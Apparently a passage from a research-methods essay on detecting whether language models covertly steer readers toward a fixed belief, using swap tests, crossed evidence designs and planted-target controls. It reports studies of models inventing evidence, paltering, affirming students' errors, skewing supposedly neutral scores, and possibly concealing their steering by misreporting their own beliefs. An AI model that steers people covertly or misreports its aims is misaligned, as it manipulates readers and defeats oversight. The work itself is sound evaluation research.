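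This matters for interpreting a null result. The researchers had assigned the persuaders their aim, yet the hidden games alone gave almost no sign that o3 was adapting successfully to the partner it was trying to persuade. If a language model fails to bring readers to the same belief, it may have no target belief, or it may have one and be unable to tell what its readers currently believe. Moore and colleagues add that o3's failure could partly reflect limits on planning or memory, or a poor fit with such an uncooperative partner.

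### Persuading people without reading them

In the second experiment, people replaced the program. They received the same kind of partial information and assigned values, and earned a bonus for choosing the best proposal by those values. With states hidden, o3 asked almost no questions but now won 51% of games, compared with 34% for human persuaders, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

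Moore and colleagues then calculated what the rational program would have chosen after hearing the same facts. In the hidden condition, o3 and the human persuaders would each have won only 2% of their games. Most of their successes therefore came from something other than picking the right facts for the target.

The targets almost never made a worse choice than the program would have, and in 19% of games they made a better one. Ties may be part of the explanation. When two proposals looked equally good, the program kept its first choice, while a person could do the persuader a favour without accepting a worse-looking proposal. People also volunteered information that the program would have given only when asked. Rhetoric probably helped too. In a game about school lunches, o3 claimed that a longer menu would waste 15 to 20% of the food, although the game's facts didn't include this, and the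 target eventually agreed to o3's proposal.

The third experiment used people's own values, which the researchers inferred from a survey. o3 won 43% of hidden games and 94% of revealed ones. These figures are uncertain because the researchers excluded every game in which the target's first choice didn't match the inferred values, leaving only 23 hidden and 18 revealed games for o3. With looser exclusions, o3's win rates in the two conditions no longer differed significantly, but it still outperformed human persuaders in revealed games. Measuring beliefs and values instead of assigning them can therefore make results less certain.

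A model can persuade people without an accurate picture of what they know or want, and two readers may end up with the same belief just because the same general pitch works on both.

MindGames also differs from a compensation test in two ways. It records which proposal the target chooses, not how strongly the target believes a claim. And no target starts out preferring the persuader's proposal, so a model steering toward a fixed belief state would never have to push a target back toward that state.

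### Ability and inclination

The persuaders in MindGames were told to persuade, so their results measure ability. They don't show whether a model would try to change someone's mind without being told to.

There don't appear to be published MindGames results for models newer than o3, but a related task suggests that ability has improved. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave six models 600 tasks in which they had to make fictional characters believe particular things, such as that Ava is in the break room. The models moved characters and objects between rooms to control what each character saw. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to outperform people. But the characters always did as they were told, and the model didn't have to ask what they believed, so the task is closer to the revealed condition than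 to the hidden one. Slater and colleagues also note that their results don't show when a model would be inclined to pursue such a goal.

To study inclination, the experimenter has to leave the goal out of the prompt, but a run that includes it is a useful comparison. Suppose the experimenter tells the model to bring every reader to 0.7, and the endpoint slope stays where it would be if every reader got the same text. Then the model can't judge or change these readers' beliefs well enough, and a null result without the instruction is weak evidence about its aims. If the slope falls close to 0 with the instruction and returns to the same-text level without it, the model was able to compensate and didn't, at least for that claim. The comparison isn't perfect, because an instruction to steer also draws the model's attention to what the reader believes, and in BASIS just telling models to consider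 the user's beliefs often changed their answers.

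## Measuring the change in the text and where readers end up

The experiment should measure both how the model's text changes from one reader to the next and what each reader believes afterwards, because either measurement alone can mislead. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write political messages tailored to individual readers. The messages persuaded people, but on average no more than untailored messages did. An experimenter who studied only the text would probably have found adaptation, even though the tailoring had no detectable effect on persuasion. Measuring only final beliefs can mislead because a strong push that is the same for every reader can also bring their probabilities closer together.

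### Three ways to measure the text

The most direct method is to code what each text contains. Before the model writes, the experimenter lists the relevant facts for and against working from home. Coders then mark which facts each text mentions, how early, and with what hedges. They need the list to spot what the model left out. Software can do some of this work. *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026), for example, describes chatbot sessions with a running record of which target facts had been covered.

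Simple word counts can help too. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) measured nine features of online arguments, including length, links and definitive words such as "certainly". It also calculated how dissimilar two texts were, as 1 minus the share of their combined vocabulary that appeared in both. The same measure could compare the text written for the doubter with the text written for the believer. A model's wording varies between runs, so the comparison also needs the dissimilarity between two texts written for the same reader as a baseline.

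Coders often disagree, especially about broad categories. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, studied people who asked a chatbot for everyday advice while it sometimes pursued a hidden incentive. Two trained annotators chose the same label for the chatbot's tactic in only 55% of 98 messages. Narrow checklists probably work better. Ruan and colleagues gave a model a separate checklist for each case, and its scores agreed well with those of human experts (weighted kappa of 0.83 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). Whoever codes the text shouldn't know which reader it was for.

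A second method is to rate the text's stance, for instance from −10 (strongly against the claim) to +10 (strongly for it). This takes little effort and can detect a change of tone that a list of facts misses. But a text with a strong stance may convince nobody. Shen and colleagues applied four existing frameworks for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion to 1,035 conversations. Of the nine resulting scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with how far people's beliefs moved, at just 0.14. Most of these frameworks were meant to detect tactics rather than predict belief change, so the result doesn't show that they fail at their intended task. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) likewise treats how persuasive people find a text and how far it moves them as separate outcomes.

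The third method measures the push directly by giving the text to a standard panel of readers. The experimenter assigns panel members to texts at random, so each text gets readers with a similar mix of starting beliefs. The push is the panel members' average change in log-odds after reading the text, minus the average change among people who read something irrelevant. The experimenter can then plot each text's push against the starting belief of the reader it was written for. The line slopes down under compensation, stays flat under a constant push and slopes up under accommodation.

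The drawback is noise. In Shen and colleagues' study, changes in belief had a standard deviation of about 22 points out of 100, or roughly 0.9 in log-odds near the middle of the scale. At that level, about 80 readers per text give a standard error of 0.1. This would easily distinguish a push of 3.58 from one of 0.81, but few real replies are likely to push anyone as hard as 3.58. It therefore makes sense to use the panel for the main result and coding to find out what in the text produced it.

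### The swap test

The swap test extends the panel by giving every text to readers with different starting beliefs. Suppose a model compensates fully toward a target of 0.9 and writes one text for each of the three readers. If the readers are standard ones, they finish here:

| Reader's starting belief | Text for the 0.2 reader | Text for the 0.5 reader | Text for the 0.8 reader |
|---|---|---|---|
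| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The diagonal shows the readers who got the text written for them, and all of them finish at 0.9. The doubter's text multiplies a reader's odds by 36, so it moves the believer from 4:1 to 144:1, a probability of about 0.99. The believer's text multiplies the odds by only 2.25, so the doubter who reads it finishes at 0.36 and still thinks the claim is probably false.

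Each row shows where one kind of reader ends up after reading each text. Here the endpoints fall from left to right because the model writes weaker texts for readers who need less persuasion. Under a constant push, every row is flat because a given kind of reader ends up in the same place whichever text they read.

Under accommodation, the endpoints rise from left to right. If the model moves each reader's log-odds 50% further from zero, the doubter finishes at 0.11 with their own text, 0.20 with the undecided reader's and 0.33 with the believer's. The believer finishes at 0.67, 0.80 and 0.89 with the same three texts. If readers converge for their own reasons, such as adopting a figure that every text quotes, all nine endpoints are about the same.

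Each column gives the same-text slope, which is 1 here because the readers are standard. With real readers the slope may be lower, so the diagonal is evidence of compensation only if it is flatter than the columns.

This arithmetic assumes that a text shifts every reader's log-odds by the same amount, but a text may answer an objection that only the doubter has. If the assumption holds, the doubter's and believer's final log-odds should add up to the same total whether they read their own texts or each other's. In the table, both totals are about 4.4. A higher total with their own texts would mean that those texts suit their intended readers in some way beyond their general strength.

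Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, ran something close to a swap test with people, although they matched texts to demographics rather than beliefs. In two experiments with 658 and 642 participants, each person read six short appeals for cancer charities, three written by GPT-4.5 and three by people. Some appeals targeted the participant's own age group, sex, politics and religiosity, some were untargeted, and some targeted the opposite profile. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see an appeal aimed at a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

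In both experiments, participants found GPT-4.5's mismatched appeals less persuasive than its generic ones, while its matched appeals did no better than the generic ones. The human-written appeals showed no significant differences. (Donations were less consistent, with matched appeals raising significantly more than generic ones only in the second experiment.) So a model's text may be less persuasive just because it is obviously meant for someone else. In a belief swap, this could keep the believer well below 0.99 even if the doubter's text made a very strong case.

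As a precaution, the experimenter can remove phrases such as "since you doubt this" from every text, including the copies that go to the intended readers. The experimenter can also have the model write a fourth text without knowing the reader's belief, to measure how far the readers move when nothing is mismatched.

### Asking for the endpoint

Shen and colleagues asked people "To what extent do you believe this statement?" on a slider from 0 to 100, where 0 meant both strong disagreement and "definitely false". Someone who answers 70 may mean that they agree fairly strongly, not that the claim has a probability of 0.7. Log-odds make sense only for probabilities, so it is better to ask how likely the claim is. Shen and colleagues also asked how confident people were in their belief, which helps distinguish a reader at 0.5 who has studied the evidence from one who has never thought about it.

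Whether a claim is affirmed or negated can also affect the measurements. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), 391 people in the UK read online comments about three topics, such as universal basic income. Half of the participants saw each claim in a negated form. The wording affected their starting beliefs on two topics but didn't significantly affect how far they moved on any of the three. Wording may therefore shift the estimated target without changing the slope much. Experimenters can randomise the wording between readers and give each reader the same version in the before and after measurements.

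In longer conversations, researchers can ask for the reader's belief after every message. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. They found that about half of the people they analysed barely changed their beliefs, while the rest changed theirs a lot early on and then partly reverted. But they warn that repeated questions may encourage people to keep their answers stable, which would raise the slope. Asking some readers only at the beginning and end would show whether this happens.

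**Delayed follow-up.** A belief that people report right after a conversation may be a lasting change or a polite response to what they just read. Shen and colleagues note that their study can't distinguish the two. Suppose the three readers all reach 0.9, then half of each reader's movement in log-odds fades over a month. The result would look like partial compensation, with a slope of 0.5 instead of 0, but the estimated target would still be 0.9. A follow-up can still recover the target after much of the convergence has faded, though less precisely. The experimenter should decide in advance which measurement counts as the endpoint.

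**Regression to the mean.** Random error in the first answer makes readers appear to converge even if they have read nothing, because people whose first answer was unusually high or low tend to give a less extreme one the next time. One remedy is to ask for the starting belief twice, using the first answer to choose readers and the second as the baseline. The test also needs a no-conversation group to show how much convergence comes from answering again. Moore and colleagues used a slightly stronger control, in which people rated one claim, such as whether social media makes people stupid, but talked to the chatbot about something else, such as whether dogs are better than cats. This also accounts for any effect of chatting with a machine.

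**Floors and ceilings.** A reader who starts at the top of a scale can only stay there or move down, so careless answers alone will bring the extremes closer together. Sliders allow finer answers than five-point scales but still have ends. Log-odds are also infinite at 0 and 100%, so the experimenter has to replace those answers. Replacing 100% with 99% gives a log-odds of 4.6, while 99.9% gives 6.9. A few such readers can change the slope considerably, so the experimenter should fix the replacement rule beforehand and check the results under another one.

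### Slope, spread and sample size

The other statistic to report besides the endpoint slope is the spread, which is the standard deviation of the endpoints. The two are related by

$$\mathrm{Var}(e) = s^2\,\mathrm{Var}(b) + \sigma^2,$$

where $e$ is the endpoint, $b$ the starting belief, $s$ the slope and $\sigma$ the standard deviation among readers who started from the same belief.

Reporting both the slope and the spread helps distinguish steering from confusion. Suppose starting beliefs have a standard deviation of 1.4 in log-odds, and the no-conversation group has a slope of 0.9 and a $\sigma$ of 0.7, which gives a spread of 1.44. If a model brings everyone to a common target with the same $\sigma$, the slope falls to 0 and the spread to 0.7. A confusing conversation that left people answering almost at random could also give a slope of 0, but the spread might still be 1.44 or more,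 because the readers would have lost their old beliefs without coming to share a new one.

Slopes below 1 are common even without a fixed target. *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) tested messages that encouraged people to care more about the environment. Across real and simulated participants combined, the slope of final on starting views was 0.70 for beliefs about climate change and 0.76 for support for climate policy. About a third of participants had read a fixed statement rather than chatting, so compensation by the chatbot is unlikely to be the main reason for these low slopes. Tests therefore need to compare their results with those of people who had no relevant conversation, as well as with the same-text slope.

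A small difference in slope takes many readers to detect. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference $\delta$ from a known slope, the number of readers is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(b)}.$$

If $\sigma$ is 22 points, as in Shen and colleagues' study, and equal numbers of readers start at 20, 50 and 80%, the starting beliefs have a standard deviation of 24.5 points. Distinguishing a slope of 0.9 from exactly 1 then takes about 630 readers. If the slope of 1 is instead estimated from a control group, the experiment needs about 1,260 readers in each group, or about 2,500 in all. Distinguishing 0.5 from 1 takes only about 50 per group, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the slopes.

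These figures assume that each reader gets a newly written text. If all the doubters read the same reply, any quirk of that reply will look like an effect of their starting belief, and adding more readers won't fix it. The model should therefore write many texts for each starting belief.

### Simulated readers and people

Recruiting 2,500 people is expensive, so it matters how closely the belief changes of cheaper simulated readers match people's.

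Shen and colleagues compared the two directly, using a dataset called PUPPET. Their 1,035 participants each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and exchanged 5 to 10 messages with GPT-4o. Depending on the condition, GPT-4o had a harmful hidden incentive, a prosocial one or none, and it either used the participant's profile or didn't. Participants rated a related statement before and after the conversation, and their ratings moved an average of about 16 points, up or down.

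The researchers then gave four models each conversation and the participant's first rating, and asked them to predict the final one. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. GPT-4o did best, with a typical error (root mean square) of 20 points. That is only slightly better than ignoring the conversation and predicting the average change for every participant, which would have given a typical error of about 22 points, the standard deviation of the changes. Adding the participants' demographics and personality scores didn't consistently help.

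The models did better on averages, with mean errors between 1.6 points too low and 2.8 too high. This is encouraging for the swap test, which needs group averages rather than predictions for individuals. But an error that depends on the reader's starting belief would distort the slope even if it averaged out to zero.

Pohl and colleagues found an error in simulated readers that could look like a target near 0.5. They created a simulated counterpart for each of their 391 participants and showed it the same comments. When the counterparts had the participants' real starting beliefs, five of six models had no significant overall bias. But most of the models gave too many neutral answers and too few extreme ones, and this pull toward neutral would lower the endpoint slope. They also changed their answers more often than people did, but usually by less. When the models had to estimate the starting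 beliefs from demographics and personality, all six got the final beliefs significantly wrong.

Simulated readers can also respond to the wrong things. Moore and colleagues tested a persuader that only repeated that a claim was true or false. One simulated reader moved from 0.03 to 0.92 on a claim about internet censorship in response to this repetition, but hardly moved when GPT-5 made arguments. In another case, a simulated reader began at 0.01 on whether felons should regain the vote and finished at 0.93 after arguments in favour. When it began at 0.99 and heard arguments against, it stayed at 0.99. The endpoint slope between these two runs is only 0.22, so an experimenter would see strong convergence even though the arguments against had no effect.

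Doudkin and colleagues found that simulating participants also exaggerates belief change. Simulated versions of their participants finished about 7.5 points higher on belief in climate change than the people themselves, after adjusting for starting beliefs. For invented participants, the gap was 11 points.

A mixed panel of models may not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues had eight models judge replies from an online forum where people post a view and mark the replies that change their mind. The models' judgements agreed only slightly with the original posters' (kappa of 0.08 to 0.18, where 0 is chance), and GPT-5.5 did best. The models' judgements agreed much more with one another than with people's, so averaging across models would leave most of their shared errors in place. Definitive language also made replies slightly more persuasive to people but had no significant effect on the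 models. If a language model steered the believer mainly by adding hedges, simulated readers might not show the effect.

Moore and colleagues compared simulated readers' final beliefs with those of real people who had started from similar beliefs. The simulations' average error was about 0.14 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and using another person's answers as the prediction gave an error of 0.15. This suggests that much of the error in predicting individuals comes from real differences between people, though the evidence is weak because the comparison covered only one claim.

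Moore and colleagues also built a reader that keeps an explicit network of related beliefs and updates it by fixed rules, using a language model only to interpret messages and write replies. It was less lopsided than the ordinary simulated readers and didn't overreact to bare assertion. The choice of reader also changed how the persuaders ranked. The one that only repeated the claim came first or second of six with the ordinary simulated readers, and last with the rule-based one.

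Simulated readers are therefore useful for checking that an experiment works and for choosing which claims to test, but evidence of steering should come from people. Scripted readers can state the starting beliefs and collect the model's replies, which a human panel then reads in a swap test. This costs less than having thousands of people hold their own conversations, and it works for single replies. In a longer conversation, the model's later messages depend on the reader's responses, so a panel reading the transcript sees someone else's answers as well as the model's text.

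## Controls that separate steering from innocent explanations

Good tutoring can look like steering under the three steps of the test, because a tutor also compensates for what each student believes. Suppose one student believes that heavy things always sink and another believes that small things always float. The tutor shows the first a floating log and the second a sinking pebble, and both come to believe that density determines what floats. The tutor gave different explanations, fitted each to the student's mistake, and brought both students to the same belief.

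Research on teaching describes good explanations in much the same terms. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) notes that an explanation written for a student's particular error can address the misconception behind it, while a generic one leaves students to work out which parts apply to them. *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* models a teacher who chooses examples by anticipating what the learner will infer. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* suggests judging explanations by how well they shift people's beliefs from their starting point toward a target. The equation for compensation also describes a teacher who explains this way.

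Steering and teaching differ in the source of the target belief. In the work on Bayesian teaching, people were learning to predict an AI classifier, so the classifier's real behaviour set the target, and a classifier that behaved differently would have set a different target. An experimenter can change the evidence and check whether a language model's target changes too.

### Crossing starting beliefs with evidence

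The experimenter gives the model a packet of studies and asks it to explain them to a reader. Half of the readers start out assigning the claim a probability of 0.2, and half start at 0.8. Within each group, half of the packets support the claim and half oppose it. Suppose a supporting packet multiplies a standard reader's odds by 9 and an opposing packet divides them by 9, a change of 2.20 in log-odds either way. The table gives the endpoints that four kinds of model would produce.

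| Starting belief | Evidence | Reports the evidence | Corrects readers' mistakes | Fixed target of 0.7 | Accommodates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | For | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | For | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | Against | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | Against | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.89 |

There are two columns for honest models because readers can disagree for different reasons. A model that only reports the packet preserves the gap between the readers' log-odds. If their opinions came from mistakes, a model that also corrects those mistakes brings both readers to where an undecided person would end up after reading the packet. The accommodating model moves readers' log-odds 50% further from zero whatever the packet contains.

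Two numbers summarise each column. With $E$ as the push of the packet, +2.20 or −2.20, the endpoint in log-odds is

$$e = \alpha + s\,b + h\,E,$$

where $s$ is the endpoint slope and $h$ is the share of the evidence that gets through to the reader. Reporting gives $s = 1$ and $h = 1$, and accommodation gives $s = 1.5$ and $h = 0$. Correcting mistakes and steering toward 0.7 both give $s = 0$. They differ only in $h$, which is 1 for the tutor and 0 for the model with a fixed target.

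No single row is enough. When the doubter gets evidence for the claim, honest reporting and steering lead to nearly the same belief, 0.69 and 0.70. The two push in opposite directions only when the evidence agrees with the reader. A believer who gets supporting evidence should become more confident, but a model with a target of 0.7 has to lower that reader's confidence. Rows where the evidence agrees with the reader can't separate honesty from accommodation, because the believer finishes at about 0.9 either way. Separating those two requires readers whom the evidence contradicts.

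Measuring $h$ with real readers also requires a comparison group that reads the packet without the model. If $h$ is 0.6 for people who read the studies themselves and 0.2 for people who read the model's explanation, the packet's effect is only a third as large when it comes through the model.

If the claim is about a familiar subject, such as working from home, the model might reasonably discount a packet that contradicts everything else it has read, which would lower $h$ without any steering. An invented claim, such as one about a fictional fertiliser, avoids this problem, but the model is unlikely to have a target belief about it. Real studies published after the model's training data ends are probably the best compromise, where they exist.

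Telling a model to be a tutor also doesn't guarantee that it will teach honestly. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) describes "Agreeable Inaccuracies", in which a tutoring model affirms a student's false statement, such as that ice freezes at 32°C. The researchers trained their model to encourage students and penalized it for discouraging comments, and it made these errors at an elevated rate. A few questions with undisputed answers would show whether the model under test corrects its readers at all.

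### Why accuracy and persuasiveness are not enough

The crossed design takes a lot of work. It might be unnecessary if people can tell that true claims have more good evidence behind them, because honest text could then be recognised by how well it persuades. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. They then talked to a model that had been randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

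The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. The prompt allowed the model to invent evidence in the first two and required accurate and truthful arguments in the third.

| Model | Change in belief when arguing for | Change in belief when arguing against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, required to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |

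Without the accuracy requirement, the model moved people about as far toward mostly false theories as away from them. People's impressions didn't help either. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against, and rated the two versions of the model as about equally unbiased. (One difference did favour the truth. Arguments against the theories produced more very large changes, with 16% of people moving at least 40 points, compared with 7% for arguments in favour.)

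Requiring the model to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for the theories by about two thirds and left the effect of arguing against them roughly unchanged. This is partly because the model failed to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was told to, and often ended up arguing against it while setting out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. The comparison is between separately recruited groups, and the researchers treat the third experiment as exploratory, but the difference is large.

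Fact-checking can't replace the crossed design either. When the accuracy-constrained model did argue for a theory, its effect was still 64% as large as the standard model's. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, or misleading people with true statements, for instance by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out context. A model with a target of 0.7 could do the same with a packet of real studies. Every sentence would pass a fact-check, and only the low value of $h$ would reveal the steering.

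If the packets contain invented studies, the experimenter owes participants a correction. In the first experiment, a second conversation that rebutted the false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. That is reassuring, although the researchers measured belief immediately afterwards.

### Questions with no agreed answer

The evidence control is weakest on the topics where people worry most about steering. Nobody can assemble a packet that multiplies the odds of "abortion is wrong" by 9, for example. If no evidence bears on a claim, even an honest explainer's endpoint can't shift with the evidence, so a value of $h$ near 0 can't show whether the model is steering. A model that gives everyone a fair account of both sides may also leave some readers less certain, which would look like steering toward a target near 0.5.

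A partial remedy is to test the factual claims that such disputes partly depend on, such as whether the death penalty deters murder. Even there, the evidence is mixed, and a model could teach readers toward a credence of 0.7 because that is its actual estimate. New evidence would still distinguish this model from one with a fixed target.

A second remedy is to compare models. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of identical models discuss 20 controversial topics for 20 turns without assigning them a side. After every turn, they asked each model to rate its position from 1 to 5. Different models settled at different levels, with Grok 4.1 on the supportive side and Claude Haiku below the midpoint. If two models have read much the same evidence but bring readers to different endpoints, the evidence alone can't explain both. But one model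 may simply be wrong, so the comparison shows that something about the model affects where readers end up without showing that the model is steering them.

### Opinions and requests

Ko and Geiping's result also raises the simpler possibility that a model may have a default stance and state it to anyone who asks. If that stance makes every text favourable, testing readers who start beyond the suspected target will expose it. The swap test will show whether readers are just copying a figure that the model states.

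Another control is to ask the model for its own probability in a separate conversation with no reader. If it answers 0.7 and its readers converge on 0.7, it may be teaching what it believes to be true. The same convergence is more suspicious if the model answers 0.4, because neither candour nor honest teaching explains the mismatch. However, a model that is concealing its steering could misreport its own probability.

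Another innocent explanation is that the model is doing what the reader asked. A doubter who writes "I don't see it, what am I missing?" is asking for the case in favour, and a believer who writes "am I too sure about this?" is asking for the case against. A model that follows both requests will seem to compensate. To control for this, testers can set a neutral task with the same wording for every reader, such as a 200-word summary of six studies, and have the reader's belief appear only in passing, perhaps earlier in the conversation. Coders can then check which findings the model left out for each reader.

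The experimenter must also conceal from the model how the summary will be used. In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) had GPT-4o-mini score the business sentiment of companies' earnings-call transcripts on a scale from −1 to 1. They used two prompts that were identical except that one included a sentence revealing that the scores would later help to predict stock returns. With that sentence, the scores predicted returns better, but only for the period before October 2023, when the model's knowledge ends. The model had apparently used patterns learned in training to shift supposedly neutral scores toward their intended use. A later version of the paper adds that instructions in the prompt couldn't fully remove the bias, and that users could cause it by accident through hints earlier in the conversation. The study covers one small model and one kind of task, but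 it is reason enough to avoid a prompt such as "summarise these studies so that we can see how people's opinions change".

A null result on summaries doesn't rule out steering, because a summary leaves the model little room to steer. Open-ended answers also need testing, with the same requests used for every reader.

### Text that drifts on its own

In longer conversations, a model may return to the same themes whatever the other party says. In the best-known case, Anthropic let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk freely for 30 turns. The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 conversations, about 96 times each on average. Many went from greetings to philosophy to mutual gratitude, and ended in spiritual language, emoji and silence. Anthropic, which had not trained the model to do this, called it a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state that a process tends to reach from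 many starting points. The model also reached this state within 50 turns in about 13% of safety tests that gave it a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one.

Other models' conversations end differently. In later Anthropic experiments, 55% of Claude Mythos Preview's conversations with itself ended in coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish. Anthropic also reported that the blissful ending had disappeared from its models by the 4.5 generation. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) contradicts this for at least one model. In its 60-message conversations, four of the seven models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached the blissful state in the first half and stayed there. The two groups used different prompts and ways of classifying the endings, which may account for the disagreement.

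This is equifinality, and it resembles steering closely enough to fool the arithmetic. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed 20 texts through chains of 50 rewrites, in which each model received only the previous model's version. They fitted a line predicting a property of the last text, such as its toxicity or length, from the same property of the first. With slope $s$ and intercept $I$, they defined the attractor's strength as $1-s$ and its position as $I/(1-s)$. The second expression is the formula for recovering a target state from readers' endpoints. Every combination of model, task and property gave an attractor, although there was no reader whose belief the text could have been aimed at. The pull was strongest when the models had to continue a text and weakest when they had to rephrase it. (The models were small or are now old, so the exact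 values matter less than the method.)

The cause of the drift is unclear. The forum post *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state* suggests it might come from the dynamics of conversation, the models' preferences or their limitations. On the first account, which its author finds most plausible, each message is slightly simpler, more confident or harder to contradict than the last, and the small changes add up. The author also notes that calling a state joyous is different from steering the conversation toward it. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also attribute the drift to the dynamics of dialogue, because models reached the same region from different starting points. That argument is weak by itself, since a model that was steering would do the same.

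Drift toward a favourite theme matters in a test of belief if the theme affects the reader. A model that always ended up talking about how uncertain everything is might leave every reader near 0.5. Short conversations reduce this risk. When Anthropic let the copies of Claude Opus 4 end their conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual phase.

Convergence without steering is more likely when the readers are simulated, because both parties are then language models and each can influence the other. When Ko and Geiping had different models debate each other, numerical representations of the two models' text ended up about 24% closer on average than when each model talked to itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way toward its partner's usual endpoint, and Claude Haiku moved about a quarter. If a model as easily influenced as GPT-4.1 nano played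 the readers, they might all converge on the persuader's way of talking, and perhaps on its opinions, even if the persuader's text did not compensate for their differences.

### Replaying another reader's replies

To tell drift from compensation, the experimenter can vary the reader's reply partway through the conversation. For example, two doubters might start at 0.2 and get the same first message from a model with a suspected target of 0.7. One then reports being at 0.6, and the other reports still being at 0.2. The experimenter saves both replies, adds each one to the conversation right after the first message, and has the model continue many times from there.

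A compensating model should now push about five times as hard after the second reply, because 0.2 is 2.23 from the target in log-odds and 0.6 is only 0.44 from it. A drifting model should continue in much the same way after either reply. Both replies were real answers to the same message, so the conversation still makes sense. It might not if the experimenter inserted the believer's replies halfway through the doubter's conversation.

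A replay can also cover the whole conversation. Suppose the model closes half of the remaining gap to its target with each of three messages. The doubter finishes at 0.64 when the messages respond to their own reports. If the experimenter secretly sends the model the believer's reports instead, the messages push the doubter's belief slightly down, and the doubter finishes at 0.13. Under pure drift, the doubter would finish at the same value both times.

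*Do it yourself: discerning the effects of self-directed activity on conceptual learning* used a Bayesian Yoking Procedure to study how children learn about water displacement. The researchers used each child's pretest answers to estimate how strongly the child believed that displacement depends on size, material or mass, and matched the child to one of six profiles. During the learning phase, children in the yoked group saw responses worked out for their profile. An experimenter could similarly give each reader a conversation that the model had held with someone of the same starting belief. If these readers finish where the original readers did, the starting belief was enough to produce the convergence, and the model's reactions to each person's replies added little.

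### Models with a known target

None of these controls shows that the test can detect steering when it is there. The experimenter also needs positive controls, which are models deliberately given a target. The easiest kind is a model instructed in its prompt to leave every reader at 60% belief. A model fine-tuned toward that target is more realistic, because its prompt contains no target. Its developers could, for example, train it with a penalty of $(p-0.6)^2$, where $p$ is a simulated reader's final probability.

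Planting several targets, such as 0.35, 0.6 and 0.85, is better than planting one. Confused readers and simulated readers that habitually give neutral answers both cluster near the middle of the scale, so a test could produce an estimate of 0.6 even without steering. This clustering would not explain an estimate that moves with the planted target.

Experimenters who plant a target in a model as a positive control also have to check that the model adopted it. Training might only teach the model to state a figure of 60%, which readers then copy. Instructions can also fail. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues told four newer models to argue for conspiracy theories. Belief rose by 23 points with Claude Opus 4.6, 21 with Grok 4 and 16 with Gemini 3 Pro, but fell by 14 with GPT-5.2, which argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations. An experimenter who used GPT-5.2 as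 a positive control on a false claim might conclude that the test had failed to detect a target, when the model had not adopted one.

Analysts shouldn't know which models have targets, and the set should include decoys, such as models trained to push everyone upward, to agree with everyone, or to teach honestly. Decoys show how often the test raises a false alarm. If 20 decoys produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper limit below 5% takes about 60 decoys with no false alarms.

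The false-alarm rate matters a lot when targets are rare. Suppose the test catches 80% of planted targets and wrongly flags 5% of decoys. A positive result then multiplies the odds of a target by 16. If one model in a hundred has a target for the claim in question, a flagged model has only about a 14% chance of having one. Planted targets may also be easier to find than ones that arise by accident, so the 80% is probably optimistic.

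### Models that cannot know the reader's belief

Negative controls make compensation impossible. In the simplest one, the model answers the question without any information about the reader, and the experimenter then randomly assigns the texts to doubters, undecided readers and believers. A text's push can then be related to its reader's starting belief only by chance. If the endpoint slope is as low as in the main experiment, the convergence came from the readers or the measurements.

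All the questions in this condition should have the same wording, so that the model can't infer readers' beliefs from how they ask.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) shows how to include such groups in an experiment with people. About a week after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, the researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to talk with a model that argued against conspiracy theories about the attempt, a quarter to receive static information, and a quarter to debate with the model whether cats or dogs make better companions. In a compensation test, the static group would show how far readers converge when the text can't adapt to them. The cats-and-dogs group would serve the same purpose as Moore and colleagues' unrelated conversations.

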